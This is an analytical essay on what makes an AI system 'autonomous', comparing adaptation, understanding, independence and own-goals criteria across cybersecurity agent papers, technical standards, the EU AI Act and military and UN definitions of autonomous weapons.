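# Adaptation, Understanding and Pattern Matching as Criteria for Calling an AI System Autonomous

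## What is the claim that autonomy needs understanding and not just pattern matching?

In computer security, people call a program autonomous when it attacks or defends computer systems without a person directing each step. Such programs are not new, but since 2023 many have contained a large language model, and companies now sell "autonomous" hackers to firms that want to test their own systems. Nobody has settled what a program must do to deserve the word. The roboticist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, proposed a demanding standard, under which an autonomous system makes choices "based on understanding, not just pattern matching". One can ask whether understanding should be required, and whether anyone could detect it by watching a system work.

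A vulnerability scanner and an AI agent can both look for weaknesses in a website. The scanner visits each page, compares the responses with a stored list of signatures (snippets of text or version numbers that usually accompany a known flaw), and reports each match. The agent might read a few pages, decide that an old booking form is the most likely way in, and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. If the site returns an error message, the agent might read it, rewrite the exploit to get past whatever blocked it, and try again. Mayoral-Vilches uses nearly the same pair to explain how new tools differ from old ones.

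An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The model by itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness" by some authors), runs the commands that the model writes, feeds the results back, keeps notes and often divides the job into sub-tasks. The scanner and the agent both follow a policy, a rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does next. Programmers wrote the scanner's policy, so one can read it and list everything the scanner might do. Most of the agent's policy was learned during the model's training and is stored in its numerical weights, where nobody can read it in the same way. Partly for this reason, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, call the older tools determinate and the agents indeterminate. They also distinguish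 vulnerability assessment, which usually runs automatically and stops at listing weaknesses, from penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, in which the tester uses the flaws that turn up.

The scanner is a clear case of pattern matching because it produces an output when the input resembles a stored case, and nothing in it represents why that output is right. If the site's owner changes the version number in the page footer without fixing the flaw, a scanner that relies on that number will miss the flaw. The agent is harder to judge. It may have worked out that a filter was stripping quotation marks from its input, or it may have applied the fix that followed most of the thousands of similar error messages in its training data.

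At least four criteria for autonomy are in circulation.

- The *independence criterion*: a system is autonomous to the extent that it acts without human involvement.
- The *adaptation criterion*: a system is autonomous if it changes what it does to reach its goal when circumstances change in ways its designers did not program for.
- The *understanding criterion*: a system is autonomous only if its choices rest on a grasp of the situation and not on learned surface regularities alone.
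- The *own-goals criterion*: a system is autonomous only if it can set or revise the goals it pursues.

The scanner is fairly independent. A timer can start it and nobody needs to check it until it finishes, whereas many firms would want a person to approve an exploit before an agent launches it. The agent is much better at adapting. Neither tool has goals of its own in the required sense, since a person chose the website and the task. Understanding is harder to judge, because the same commands could come from working out what the filter does or from imitating past fixes.

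All four criteria concern what a system is, not how closely people should supervise it. A firm may sensibly supervise an adaptive agent more closely than a scanner, since nobody can list in advance what the agent will do.

### The argument from robotics

Mayoral-Vilches starts from a distinction between automation and autonomy that he regards as well established in robotics. Automation means carrying out predefined steps without a human performing them, as when a factory robot makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous robot has to perceive its surroundings, reason about what it is unsure of, and adjust its actions to reach its goal in situations its designers never programmed. He says the mark of autonomy is "intelligent adaptation" rather than the ability to handle a complex environment, since automation can cope with complexity too. He holds that reaching such adaptation takes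 a different architecture, not merely more sensors and computing power.

The robot case is persuasive as far as it goes. If the welding robot is given a part that sits two centimetres out of place, it welds the wrong spot, and a robot that detects the shift and corrects for it is plainly doing something more. But the example makes it easy to treat adaptation and understanding as the same thing. In many robots, engineers wrote the component that estimates where the part is and how uncertain that estimate is, so when the robot adapts, they can point to the information that explains why. Nobody wrote a corresponding component into a language model, so an agent built on one may adapt just as well without making clear what, if anything, it has understood.

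The paper then sets out six levels of autonomy, adapted from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. It marks each level with ticks and crosses for four tasks: planning what to try, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them, and mitigating them with countermeasures.

| Level | Name | Tasks with a tick | Example | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | None | Impossible in practice | Everything |
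| 1 | Manual tools | None | Metasploit, Nmap | Every decision |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Planning | PentestGPT | Carrying out and supervising all actions |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Planning, scanning, exploiting | AutoPT, VulnBot | Edge cases, validation, mitigation |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | All four | CAI | Oversight |
| 5 | Autonomous | All four | None | Nothing |

Mayoral-Vilches put the leading systems of mid-2025 at Levels 3 to 4 and thought Level 5 might stay theoretical. He cares about the label because buyers who mistake an automated tool for an autonomous one may stop supervising it.

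### Which criterion does the argument rest on?

Adaptation and understanding can occur separately, although the opening of the paper treats them as interchangeable. A modern fuzzer, a tool that security testers already use, feeds a program mutated inputs, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code, and mutates those further. It changes its behaviour in response to results and finds flaws that its author never imagined, but nobody would say that it understands what a flaw is. Conversely, a security analyst may understand exactly why an alarm is false but be unable to adapt her response, because her employer requires her to follow the written procedure without exception.

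The table of levels has no column for either property. Levels 4 and 5 both have four ticks, and Levels 0 and 1 both have four crosses, so the six levels show only four distinct patterns. It is also unclear what a tick means, though it seems to mean that the system, rather than its user, decides how to do a task, which is closer to independence than to understanding. A tick can't mean that the system performs the task, because Nmap scans networks and Metasploit delivers exploits, yet both are at Level 1, which has crosses under scanning and exploiting.

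The difference between Level 4 and Level 5 appears only in the accompanying descriptions. A Level 4 system works within particular domains and still needs human oversight, while a Level 5 system handles every task in all conditions with no human intervention. The paper's objections to vendors' claims of "full autonomy" mostly concern independence from people, though a defender of the scheme could emphasise "all conditions" and say that Level 5 means adaptation without limits. Mayoral-Vilches argues that a tool that runs for hours towards one goal is not truly autonomous if people must click to let it continue, and that it reaches Level 3 at most. He also counts review after the fact as human involvement, and he holds that any veto point makes people part of the decision and rules out Level 5. This is the strictest form of the independence criterion, and it is his main argument against XBOW,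 a commercial hacking agent whose findings staff checked before submitting them.

Other entries in the list have a different basis. Some vendors cite their automated checks on an agent's findings as a sign of autonomy, but he replies that these are scripted tests, which cannot settle a novel case. This is an argument from adaptation, perhaps from understanding. He also disputes the idea that autonomy will arrive sooner in cyberspace than in the physical world, saying that networks change by the hour and that nobody has shown the claim to be true. The remaining complaints, about redacted logs and inflated advertising, concern honesty and would hold under any criterion for autonomy.

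Mayoral-Vilches writes that the new agents reason about their approach, change strategy as they go and interpret the results, "much like a human hacker would". If intelligent adaptation is what makes a system autonomous, one would expect him to call these agents largely autonomous, with limits. Instead he calls them semi-autonomous, for two reasons. The first is that Level 3 systems work well until something unexpected happens. This fits his definition, but it is an empirical claim about how well systems could adapt in mid-2025, and better models could overturn it. The second is that people review the work, which is not part of his definition and would not change if the models improved. He also begins by calling the step from automation to autonomy qualitative and ends by saying that the two form "a continuum". These views are compatible if a new kind of architecture is what makes higher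 degrees of autonomy possible, but he does not say so.

Two invented systems show how much depends on the choice of criterion. Mole is an agent that a bank uses to test its network. The bank has patched everything on the standard lists, so the usual attacks fail. Without having been told about printers, Mole finds one that still stores an administrator's old password and uses that password to reach the payroll server. But an employee has to click "approve" before Mole changes anything on the bank's machines. Curfew is a forty-line script that tries the factory password on each device in a warehouse every night and disconnects any device that accepts it. Nobody reviews what it does. When the warehouse renumbers its network, Curfew keeps trying the old addresses.

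Curfew is autonomous by the independence criterion but not by the adaptation criterion, and the reverse is true of Mole. Neither picks its own goals. Curfew clearly understands nothing, and we can't yet say whether Mole understands anything, because published accounts of break-ins may well contain the printer trick. If the employee goes on holiday and the bank sets approvals to automatic, the veto rule no longer counts against Mole, even though its scaffold and model weights are unchanged. That makes sense if "autonomous" describes an arrangement between a system and the people around it, but it is odd if autonomy depends on how the system makes its choices.

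One could repair the argument by reading it as three separate requirements, so that a system must adapt, understand and act without any veto. This reading is coherent, but the understanding requirement then has no practical effect, because the paper disqualifies every system it discusses on other grounds and offers no way to check for understanding.

Mayoral-Vilches also has a commercial interest, because he works for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops CAI, the only system his table places at Level 4. In *CAI Fluency*, a guide to the tool, Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues (2025) list XBOW among the "closed source alternatives to CAI" and ask commercial users to obtain a licence. In the June paper, he discloses his affiliation and calls CAI "our current work". He also criticises vendors for publishing redacted logs and presents CAI as the example of how to publish them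 properly. His interest doesn't show that his argument is wrong, and he calls his own product semi-autonomous too, but it is a reason to check the criterion on its merits before accepting a ranking of competitors that depends on it.

### What later work made of the distinction

The *CAI Fluency* guide reprints the table of ticks and crosses but rewrites the descriptions beside it. The new descriptions focus mainly on how much human oversight remains, rather than on tools and tasks. Level 3 becomes "conditional automation", Level 4 becomes "high automation", and Level 5 becomes a system that operates completely independently. The descriptions now contradict the table in at least one place, because the Level 2 description gives automated vulnerability scanning as an example, while the table marks scanning as absent at Level 2. One of the guide's figures also gives "CAI autonomous system" as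 an example of AI agency, while a section heading calls CAI semi-autonomous.

Mayoral-Vilches's own 2026 papers shift the definition further. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a property of a whole system, not of any one component. On this view, adding a language model to a product does not make it autonomous; a product is autonomous when the overall system has "delegated decision-making capability". Delegating is something people do, so if an organisation lets a system decide, the system has delegated authority, whatever goes on inside it. The paper also says that CAI can work from start to finish without human intervention, but a few pages later it describes CAI as "supervised automation" and says that true autonomy remains out of scope in real incident response. Both statements can be true if the first is about ability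 and the second about permission, though the paper doesn't make that distinction.

*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* also comes closest to describing a possible alternative to pattern matching. It contrasts the "pattern-matched intuitions" of language models with a method called G-CTR. A language model first reads the logs of an attack and draws a graph of the weaknesses and the routes between them. A conventional algorithm then treats attack and defence as a game and computes an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. The system summarises the result in a short text and adds it to the agent's instructions. In 44 penetration tests on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 42.9%.

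This method does have a component that represents the situation and works out consequences, and anyone can inspect it. But a language model draws the graph, matching 70–90% of the points that human experts marked, and a language model reads the advice and acts on it. If a choice made by pattern matching doesn't count as autonomous, it's hard to see why adding a calculation between two rounds of pattern matching should make it count. The doubled success rate is evidence that explicit calculation helps, but it leaves open whether the agent understands any more than before. The paper does not claim that the method makes the agent more autonomous.

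In ordinary use, "autonomously" can describe work that people guided. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent CAI "autonomously discovered" 38 vulnerabilities in three household robots: a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. Starting from little more than the product's name, CAI found an open debugging service on the lawnmower, extracted a password that the manufacturer had used for its entire fleet, and reached a server to which 267 machines were connected. The paper also states that a human operator was in the loop and that operators guided the assessment. The adverb is defensible, because the 2025 table also uses "autonomously" for single tasks at levels well below 5, but it could confuse a reader who has just learned that any veto point disqualifies a system. Because people guided the work, the result can't show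 how much of the adapting the agent did alone.

By July 2026, Mayoral-Vilches had become more careful about calling systems autonomous. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper on European product-security law, uses "automated" instead of "autonomous" because the leading agents have "partial autonomy with humans in the loop". It describes autonomy as "graded, not binary" and places current defensive agents still at Levels 3 to 4. It does not give a lack of understanding as a reason for avoiding the word.

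*A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) also combines several criteria, distinguishing autonomy from automation by adaptive behaviour, independent problem-solving and the level of human intervention. It gives a spam filter as an example of an automated system and a self-driving car as an example of an autonomous one. Yet a spam filter sorts most mail without anyone approving its decisions, so it needs little human intervention even though it adapts poorly. The definition doesn't explain how to classify a system that does well on one criterion and poorly on another.

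Five years earlier, Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, took almost the opposite view of human involvement. Ko also does not count scripted responses to set triggers as autonomy. But he defines full cyber autonomy as a partnership in which software supplies speed and scale while a person without technical training makes the strategic choices. Autonomy here means the user's independence from experts, and part of its purpose is to give that user a veto.

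An engineering proposal by Dos Santos (2026), *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, poses the strongest challenge to the contrast between understanding and pattern matching. Dos Santos cites the six levels, then recommends giving several of an agent's decisions to small classifiers, whose judgment he describes as fast and pattern-matching. They would decide whether a reported flaw is real, how severe it is and which specialised sub-agents to run. He objects that the language model evaluates its own account of an attack. It rates a database flaw as critical because flaws of that type usually are, even when the attack extracted no data. He argues that a classifier whose stated probabilities match actual frequencies would do better. The trial included only one run per condition, on one website. Still, the proposal shows that an engineer can deliberately add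 pattern matching to a system to make its decisions more reliable and still call the system autonomous.

Outside this group, autonomy more often means independence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without user involvement, and separates it from capability, which is how well the agent performs on benchmarks. It also notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks anyway, which is much the same mistake as counting completed tasks. If autonomy is a matter of degree, a point where a person can veto the system reduces its autonomy but doesn't eliminate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a 2025 intrusion in which an attacker automated 80–90% of the effort and left the critical decisions to people. Measured by degree, that intrusion was largely autonomous, but under the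 veto rule it falls short of Level 5, as does a tool with one approval button.

Some recent frameworks deal with the overlap by separating an agent's capability from the autonomy it is given. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) defines its levels only by the human's role, which is to approve each action, to supervise within preset limits with the power to stop the agent, or to be told afterwards, if at all. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance scheme for a large company, gives every agent one rating for what it can do in perception, reasoning, planning, action and adaptation, and another for how much autonomy the company allows it. The first rating informs the second but does not determine it. Under such a scheme, Mole would have a high capability rating and a low permission rating, and Curfew the reverse.

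## Which criteria do standards, laws and armed forces use?

Most official definitions of autonomy use the independence criterion, and very few use understanding. The definitions still differ, because "without human intervention" can describe what a system could do if left alone, what its designers meant it to do, or what it does in use. Mole, the bank's testing agent, could change machines without an employee's approval, but the bank has set it up to wait for approval. Mole would therefore count as independent under a definition based on what a system can do, but not under one based on how people actually run it.

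### Civil law and technical standards

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies only to "AI systems". Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each element of this definition, but they don't bind the courts.

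The Commission bases its reading of autonomy on a recital to the Act, which refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". This is the independence criterion with a very low threshold. A system must have some autonomy to count as an AI system, but this requirement excludes only systems that people operate by hand throughout. A program that produces a recommendation by itself after someone types in data meets it. So do Mole, despite its approval button, and Curfew, the forty-line script that disconnects devices with factory passwords.

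Curfew still falls outside the Act because an AI system must also infer how to generate its outputs. Under the recital, the definition should not cover systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Curfew is therefore autonomous in the Act's sense without being AI. The boundary is not clear-cut. The Commission's list of techniques that make something AI includes search methods and expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written. Yet the Commission excludes a chess program that searches through moves using a hand-written scoring rule.

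The guidelines call adaptiveness a separate dimension and "not a decisive condition". Adaptiveness in the Act means self-learning during use, after which the system may respond differently to the same input. The Commission has therefore said only that AI systems need not learn during use, which does not rule out the broader adaptation criterion. A hacking agent that rewrites its exploit after an error message, while its language model's weights stay fixed, has adapted in Mayoral-Vilches's sense. But its policy is unchanged, and it would probably behave much the same way if it met the first situation again.

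The Commission returns to adaptation in the wider sense when it explains which systems its definition excludes. Some are excluded because of their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". Others are excluded because, although they adjust themselves automatically, they do not adjust their decision-making models "in an intelligent way". That phrase is close to Mayoral-Vilches's "intelligent adaptation", and the guidelines define it no more fully than he defines his. They also treat the ability to analyse patterns as a reason to classify a system as AI. One of their examples of an AI system is a spam filter that has learned patterns from labelled emails, which is a clear case of pattern matching.

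The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), uses a very different criterion. It defines an autonomous system as one "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or supervision. This definition combines the own-goals criterion with a strict form of independence, although a system can also qualify by changing its domain of use instead of its goal. The standard calls a system "automated" if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. So what the AI Act calls autonomy is roughly what ISO/IEC calls automation, and a contract that cites both documents should specify which sense applies.

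Almost no system sold as autonomous would pass the ISO/IEC test. An agent that spent a week breaking into a network without supervision would count as automated, unless it could also decide to attack a different company or switch to a different kind of task. The same standard defines an AI system as one that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives", so an autonomous AI system would have to be able to depart from the objectives that people gave it. The two definitions are consistent, but most buyers would consider such a departure a malfunction. The standard doesn't support the understanding criterion either. According to a note to its definition of "knowledge", the term "does not imply the cognitive act of understanding".

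*Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the digital research institute bidt, objects that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others in which people set the goal beforehand. The German engineering academy acatech calls a system autonomous only if it can reach "a predetermined goal independently and adapted to the situation", without anyone controlling it or having programmed every step. This definition requires both adaptation and independence. A framework for unmanned vehicles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also refers to goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)". Because fire alarms and airbags have long acted without human control, the bidt entry adds a requirement close to the adaptation criterion, that the task be too complex for anyone to program the right behaviour for every situation.

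The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, also quoted in the glossary, defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as having a mode in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". This definition includes a requirement about how the machine should perform. A driverless tractor would therefore stop being autonomous if its collision sensor failed, though it would be more natural to say, as bidt does, that it had stopped being safe.

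In the car industry, SAE J3016, the standard behind the familiar six levels for self-driving cars, avoids the word "autonomous" and uses "driving automation" instead. Its 2021 revision gives three reasons. Roboticists had used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions, but people gradually extended it to automated functions of any kind. The word also hides whether a car depends on outside communication, in which case "cooperative" would be more accurate. And in law autonomy means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and its users' commands. The second reason concerns independence and the third is much closer to the own-goals criterion, so the standard avoids the word partly because it carries both meanings.

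SAE sets a car's automation level by how much of the driving the system performs, who has to take over when something fails, and where and when the manufacturer designed it to work. None of these criteria requires evidence about whether the system understands what it is doing. *Cybersecurity AI* calls its top level "Autonomous", which looks slightly strange next to SAE's name for its top level, "full driving automation".

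### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the fullest account of the independence criterion for AI agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, where the user may be a person or another AI agent. Its five levels differ only in the user's role. In the paper's example, a user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022, and the request, model, tools and computer are the same at every level.

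| Level | User's role | What the user does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and carries out the research, while the agent suggests search terms and completes code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, shares out the work, and can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but cannot take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off on consequential steps |
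| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

Since only the design of the interaction changes, they argue that developers decide how autonomous an agent is, and that autonomy need not rise with capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak agent can have high autonomy on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

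This use of the word is coherent, and developers can act on it, but it doesn't show whether an agent chooses well or from understanding. Mole would be at Level 4 with its approval button and at Level 5 with only an off-switch. Feng and colleagues' levels are more lenient here than Mayoral-Vilches's veto rule. An off-switch is arguably a veto, though the agent continues if nobody uses it.

Feng and colleagues want an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, to issue "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level at which an agent may run. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it interacts with users, and the body would run its own tests. A new tool or environment would require a new certificate, because either could affect when the agent asks for approval.

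The test they sketch for assigning levels is less successful because it reintroduces capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the success rate the evaluator has chosen, it counts as Level 5. If it fails, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds. The result is the least help the agent needs, which depends on the difficulty of the tasks and the chosen success rate. An agent designed to run unattended could be at Level 5 on easy tasks and Level 2 on hard ones without any change to its design. The procedure is useful, but it doesn't measure the quantity they defined.

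They also give an example that counts against relying on levels alone. Suppose a safety policy treats an agent as dangerous if it can earn money by itself. A Level 5 agent does so, and a Level 4 agent does so once a user clicks "approve". The policy might treat only the Level 5 agent as a concern, although the two pose nearly the same risk. A regulator can therefore learn very little about what an agent can do from the presence of one approval button.

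### Military definitions

The British Ministry of Defence made the clearest official use of the understanding criterion. Its doctrine on unmanned aircraft required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and to choose a course of action from that understanding, without depending on human oversight. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares this wording with eleven other official definitions and quotes a British submission to UN talks in 2016. According to the submission, a fully autonomous weapon would have to grasp what a commander intends "and perhaps more importantly why", and it "would not merely follow a pattern of rules within defined parameters". British officials drew nearly the same contrast as Mayoral-Vilches did nine years later, though he describes the lesser kind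 of system as matching patterns rather than following rules.

In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence criticised Britain's definition as "out of step" with those of its partners, which depended on whether a person intervened rather than on what the system understood. If a weapon must understand a commander's intent to be autonomous, then a weapon that finds and attacks targets without human involvement may not qualify, and a government can truthfully deny any plan to build autonomous weapons while building this one. The campaign group Article 36 made this complaint about the British position, which it thought could "appear progressive without actually applying any constraint".

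A high bar for autonomy singles out systems that would raise new questions, and Taddeo and Blanchard allow that such definitions might let regulation get ahead of the technology. But they think the drawback outweighs this benefit, because rules about hypothetical weapons don't cover existing ones. They added in 2022 that AI systems lacked the cognitive abilities in the British definition and were very unlikely to gain them. That forecast is dated, because language-model agents now take a loosely worded goal and work out the steps themselves, though people disagree about whether this amounts to understanding intent. Whether a law with the British wording applied to a drone built on such a model would depend on how that disagreement was resolved.

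When Lord Browne asked in 2019 about bringing the British government's wording into line with that of other states, ministers replied that the UN talks had not yet agreed on a definition. Britain later adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system but, as Taddeo and Blanchard note, did not abandon its earlier ones. These are hard to reconcile, because NATO's autonomous system acts "within defined parameters", which was part of the 2016 submission's description of something less than autonomy. In December 2023 another Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, found that the government had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon and urged it to adopt one.

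Most of the other definitions in the comparison date from 2012 to 2020. Some were working positions that governments have since revised, but they show how much the wording matters.

| Source | Operative words | Criterion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2018 | "understanding of the world, itself, and the situation" | Understanding | Shuts out systems that merely react |
| China, 2018 | "absence of human intervention and control", plus learning and no means of stopping | Independence and adaptation | Shuts out anything with an off-switch |
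| France, 2016 | "total absence of human supervision" | Strict independence, probably with learning | Shuts out every weapon then in existence |
| Germany, 2020 | "completely exclude the human factor" | Strict independence | Shuts out weapons whose use people still help to decide |
| Red Cross, 2016 | "autonomy in its critical functions" | Independence in selecting and attacking | Lets in some existing weapons |
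| NATO | "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness" | Adaptation, perhaps understanding | Shuts out systems with fixed rules and predictable results |
| Netherlands, 2017 | "targets matching certain predefined criteria" | Independence | Shuts out attacks that people can still call off |
| Norway, 2017 | "without any human operator intervening" | Independence | Shuts out highly automatic weapons with tight limits of place and time |
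| Switzerland | "partial or full replacement of a human" | Independence to any degree | Lets in the most |
| United States, 2012 | "without further intervention by a human operator" | Independence in selecting and engaging | Lets in weapons that people supervise |

Israel, the remaining state, gives no such test. It insists that people always decide, and that nobody should therefore describe a weapon as "deciding" anything. None of the twelve states requires a weapon to set its own goals. France comes closest, because it expected an autonomous weapon to be able to choose targets independently of the criteria its programmers had set.

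The Dutch definition is the hardest to reconcile with the understanding criterion because it includes pattern matching. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description and fires when the two match, provided that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. China's definition requires a weapon to have all five listed characteristics, including indiscriminate killing and no means of termination, and few armies would want to buy such a weapon. Taddeo and Blanchard observe that China's support for restricting autonomous weapons therefore leaves less extreme systems untouched. In 2011 the Chinese military had used a much broader description, which covered any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

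The American text, Directive 3000.09, has been the most durable. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept this test, though it dropped the word "human" before "operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so a missile that steers itself to a ship the crew has chosen is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance.

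The directive expressly counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person supervises it and can override it, whereas the veto rule in *Cybersecurity AI* would exclude it. Both apply the independence criterion, but the directive's test is whether the weapon needs a person in order to proceed, and Mayoral-Vilches's test is whether a person could stop it. The directive deals with control in separate provisions, which an autonomous weapon can satisfy. They require designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

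### The 2026 text from the UN talks

The newest wording comes from the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This definition is again based on independence, limited to three functions, and doesn't require the weapon to plan, learn or understand.

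*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks, records a dispute in September 2025 over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage" in the definition. Several delegations wanted only the two functions, while a few insisted on the third. Adding it would narrow the definition, because a weapon would have to perform all three functions to qualify. By January 2026, the chair had put "identify" back and replaced "user" with "operator", according to the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The scholar Heather Roff raised a similar question about the American directive, asking whether "select" includes detecting the target.

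The chair's draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), also kept a weapon within the definition even if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets in advance. Without such a clause, almost any weapon could fall outside the definition, since somebody always tells it what to look for. The final version is more precise. In a United Nations transcript of the session before adoption, the chair explained that people who have picked out a particular group of targets, such as one formation, have made the selection themselves. If they give only a category, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system remains an autonomous weapon. A crew that sends a drone against a convoy it has been tracking would therefore have selected the target, but if it sent the same drone to look for tanks in a valley and the drone determined which ones to attack, the drone would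 count as an autonomous weapon.

The chair also stressed that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. Taken literally, the wording means that a drone with an approval button counts as autonomous if its software could work without the button, even if no commander ever turns the button off. A military version of Mole would therefore count, although Feng and colleagues would put it at Level 4 and it would not be fully autonomous under the veto rule. The capability wording closes a loophole, because an army could otherwise keep a weapon outside the definition with a setting that it can change overnight.

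It also leaves unclear where a weapon ends. The international lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which tied each part to how the weapon worked. The adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second system may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. A surveillance radar might then become part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could feed data to one. The chair maintained that the new phrase means much the same as the old one. Sari's doubts about this seem justified, since designers can plan for integration but not for every chance combination.

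The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) was more satisfied with the draft. In August it called paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and asked states not to weaken it or reduce its scope. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists new suggestions from the chair on this paragraph, dated 31 August, and a revised draft report, dated 3 September. The chair called even the adopted version a working characterisation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations at the review conference in November and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

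### Adapting as a separate factor

Taddeo and Blanchard think most of these definitions conflate things that vary separately. They propose four aspects: autonomy, adapting capabilities, human control, and the purpose of use. On their definition, an autonomous weapon must "at the very minimum" be able to change its own internal states to pursue a given goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. It "may also" be able to change its own transition rules, which determine how it moves from one state to the next. They take this way of describing agents partly from the philosophers Floridi and Sanders. The weapon must also be able to identify, select or attack targets, and its purpose must be to exert physical force. People may operate it with or without some form of control.

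The most useful part is the distinction between autonomy and control. A system that can operate without human intervention can still be under human control, and how much control people should keep is a moral and legal question rather than an engineering one. Taddeo and Blanchard use this distinction to argue against governments that delay regulation because no fully autonomous weapon exists yet. If the important question is how much control to require, governments can address it before such a weapon exists.

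Their treatment of adaptation is harder to assess. They complain that only the French and Chinese definitions stress it, and they call this a serious omission, but their own definition makes it optional. So does the AI Act, which says a system "may exhibit adaptiveness". Optional elements don't affect what falls under a definition, though they can alert regulators to a feature that deserves separate rules. The two abilities are also harder to separate than they seem. Their example of an internal state is a neural network's configuration at a given moment, including its weights, but the weights also determine how the network responds to its inputs, so a network that changes its weights also changes its rules.

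Weapons law gives a good reason to care about learning. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons for compliance with international law, and reviewers have to foresee how a weapon will behave. If the weapon keeps learning in the field, it soon differs from the weapon the reviewers approved. A definition of autonomy based only on independence does not capture this difference, because a weapon that learns and one that follows fixed rules may need the same amount of human help.

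### Why regulators mostly chose independence

Officials can check independence more easily than understanding. To apply the American test, an inspector can examine the control panel, software and operating procedures to find out whether the weapon needs anyone to act between activation and firing. At the UN meeting in 2014, some experts asked for a measurable notion of autonomy and suggested the "ability to perform pre-programmed tasks without further human action". Mayoral-Vilches would call this automation, but the experts were willing to accept that to get a definition states could verify.

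The advantage is smaller when a definition depends on what a weapon can do. An inspector who watches a crew approve every strike learns how the crew uses the weapon, but needs access to the software to learn whether the weapon could fire without them. Engineers know how to answer that question, but there is no agreed procedure for finding out whether a targeting system understands a commander's intent, and a state accused of breaking a treaty could dispute any result.

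Independence as a criterion also covers crude systems, such as a gun turret that fires at anything warm and roughly the size of a person. The turret would understand nothing and adapt to nothing, but people would need protection from it at least as much as from a more discerning machine. The Red Cross defended its 2016 definition by saying that it "encompasses some existing weapon systems", which lets lawyers examine real cases and ask what makes some of them acceptable. The bidt glossary makes a related point about responsibility. Relatives of someone killed by an autonomous machine will care who is accountable, and probably not much whether its behaviour was programmed explicitly or learned in training.

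Another reason is that technical thresholds go out of date as machines improve, while a test based on what people do can stay the same. The UN experts noted in 2018 that autonomy is a spectrum and that people's understanding of it changes with the technology, so a threshold based on technical criteria alone would be hard to maintain. They thought accountability required attention to the human side of the use of force.

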